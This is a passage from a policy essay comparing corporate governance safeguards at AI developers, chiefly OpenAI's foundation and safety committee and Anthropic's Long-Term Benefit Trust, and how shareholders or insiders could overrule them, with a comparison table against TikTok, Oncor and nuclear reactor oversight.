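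The separation between the foundation and the company is weak, however. The California agreement requires only one foundation director besides Kolter to stay off the company's board. The others can serve on both boards, and those who do must take annual training on their separate duties. If the company's board wants to release a model quickly, the foundation directors who are supposed to restrain it may be largely the same people. The foundation can also give up the special shares that give it control of the company. The attorney general would get notice and could sue, but the agreement doesn't give the attorney general an explicit veto.

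No public record shows that the committee has halted a release. It may never have needed to, or it may have quietly asked for changes before a launch date became public. OpenAI reportedly staggered the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but at the government's request.

The foundation's power over directors and executives has a longer history. When the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the employees who threatened to leave also named two people they wanted as directors, according to Fan and Nguyen. One of them, Bret Taylor, became chair of the new board, so the staff had helped choose who would oversee their chief executive. The 2025 commitments give the overseers clearer powers but don't make a staff revolt any easier to resist.

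Pellham has always been an ordinary company, so no attorney general could demand similar promises from it on a charity's behalf. Fan and Nguyen propose to amend corporate law so that every AI startup must have a safety committee on its board. That requirement would apply to companies like Pellham. But Pellham's founder, who has 60% of the votes, would still elect the board, so the law would need to stop the founder from choosing or dismissing the committee's members.

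### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, although no government required it to. The trust has the right to elect most of the directors, which protects one decision, the choice of who sits on the board, from people who stand to profit.

The trust has used this power to choose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. There seems to be no public record of the trust removing a director or of its directors blocking a model that Anthropic's management wanted to release. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and its choice of two successful technology executives is consistent with that.

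From the beginning, shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if enough of them agreed. Anthropic described this as a failsafe. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a partly automated reference page, lists two ways they could do this until November 2025. One required 75% of the votes, excluding the trust's own shares and some others. The other required a majority of the founders and a majority of the preferred shareholders, who are mainly investors.

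The rules changed again when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. If Mowshowitz's reading of the filing is right, founders and employees acting together can now overrule the trust. Public investors probably can't overrule it on their own, which protects the trust from shareholders who want faster profits. But it has much less protection from the people who run the company, which is the protection a trust meant to check a controller most needs.

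A failsafe is reasonable because nobody elects the trustees, and they could be incompetent or fall under somebody's influence. If no one could overrule them, Anthropic might be stuck with a bad board for years. An override that also needed the consent of a court or independent directors would reduce this risk without leaving the decision to insiders.

Enforcement is another weakness. The company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust agreement, but no public official has a role like the one California's attorney general has at OpenAI. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that buying shares or subscriptions gives Claude's users no say over it. If the founders and employees weakened the trust while following the rules, an outsider might have no grounds to sue.

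### Which differences do these arrangements overcome?

The table compares how the five arrangements deal with the features that distinguish an AI developer from a defense contractor. "Partly" includes formal powers with no public record of use.

| Difference | TikTok | Oncor | Reactors | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classified contract | Overcomes it through a special law | Overcomes it through state approval of owners | Overcomes it through the licence | Overcomes it through charity law | Overcomes it through the company's own rules |
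| The product is the sensitive asset | Partly; ByteDance seems to own the original algorithm | Leaves it untouched; the fence mainly protects money | Partly; a committee controls safety decisions | Partly; the committee can halt any model | Partly; the trust picks directors, not models |
| Government contracts are a small part of the business | Overcomes it by threatening a ban | Overcomes it; buyers need approval | Overcomes it; no licence, no reactor | Overcomes it; the states had leverage over the restructuring | Partly; investors accept the trust, but no law requires it |
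| Frequent releases | Partly; Oracle has to check new code | Leaves it untouched | Leaves it untouched | Partly; the committee can act at any time | Overcomes it; the trust doesn't review releases |
| An American controller | Leaves it untouched | Overcomes it | Mostly leaves it untouched | Partly; the two boards can overlap | Partly; founders and employees can overrule the trust |
| An overseer who may misuse its power | Leaves it untouched; the president judges the sale | Partly; a state commission rules after public hearings | Partly; the security finding has no published method | Mostly overcomes it; the states can sue but don't pick directors | Overcomes it; the government has no role |
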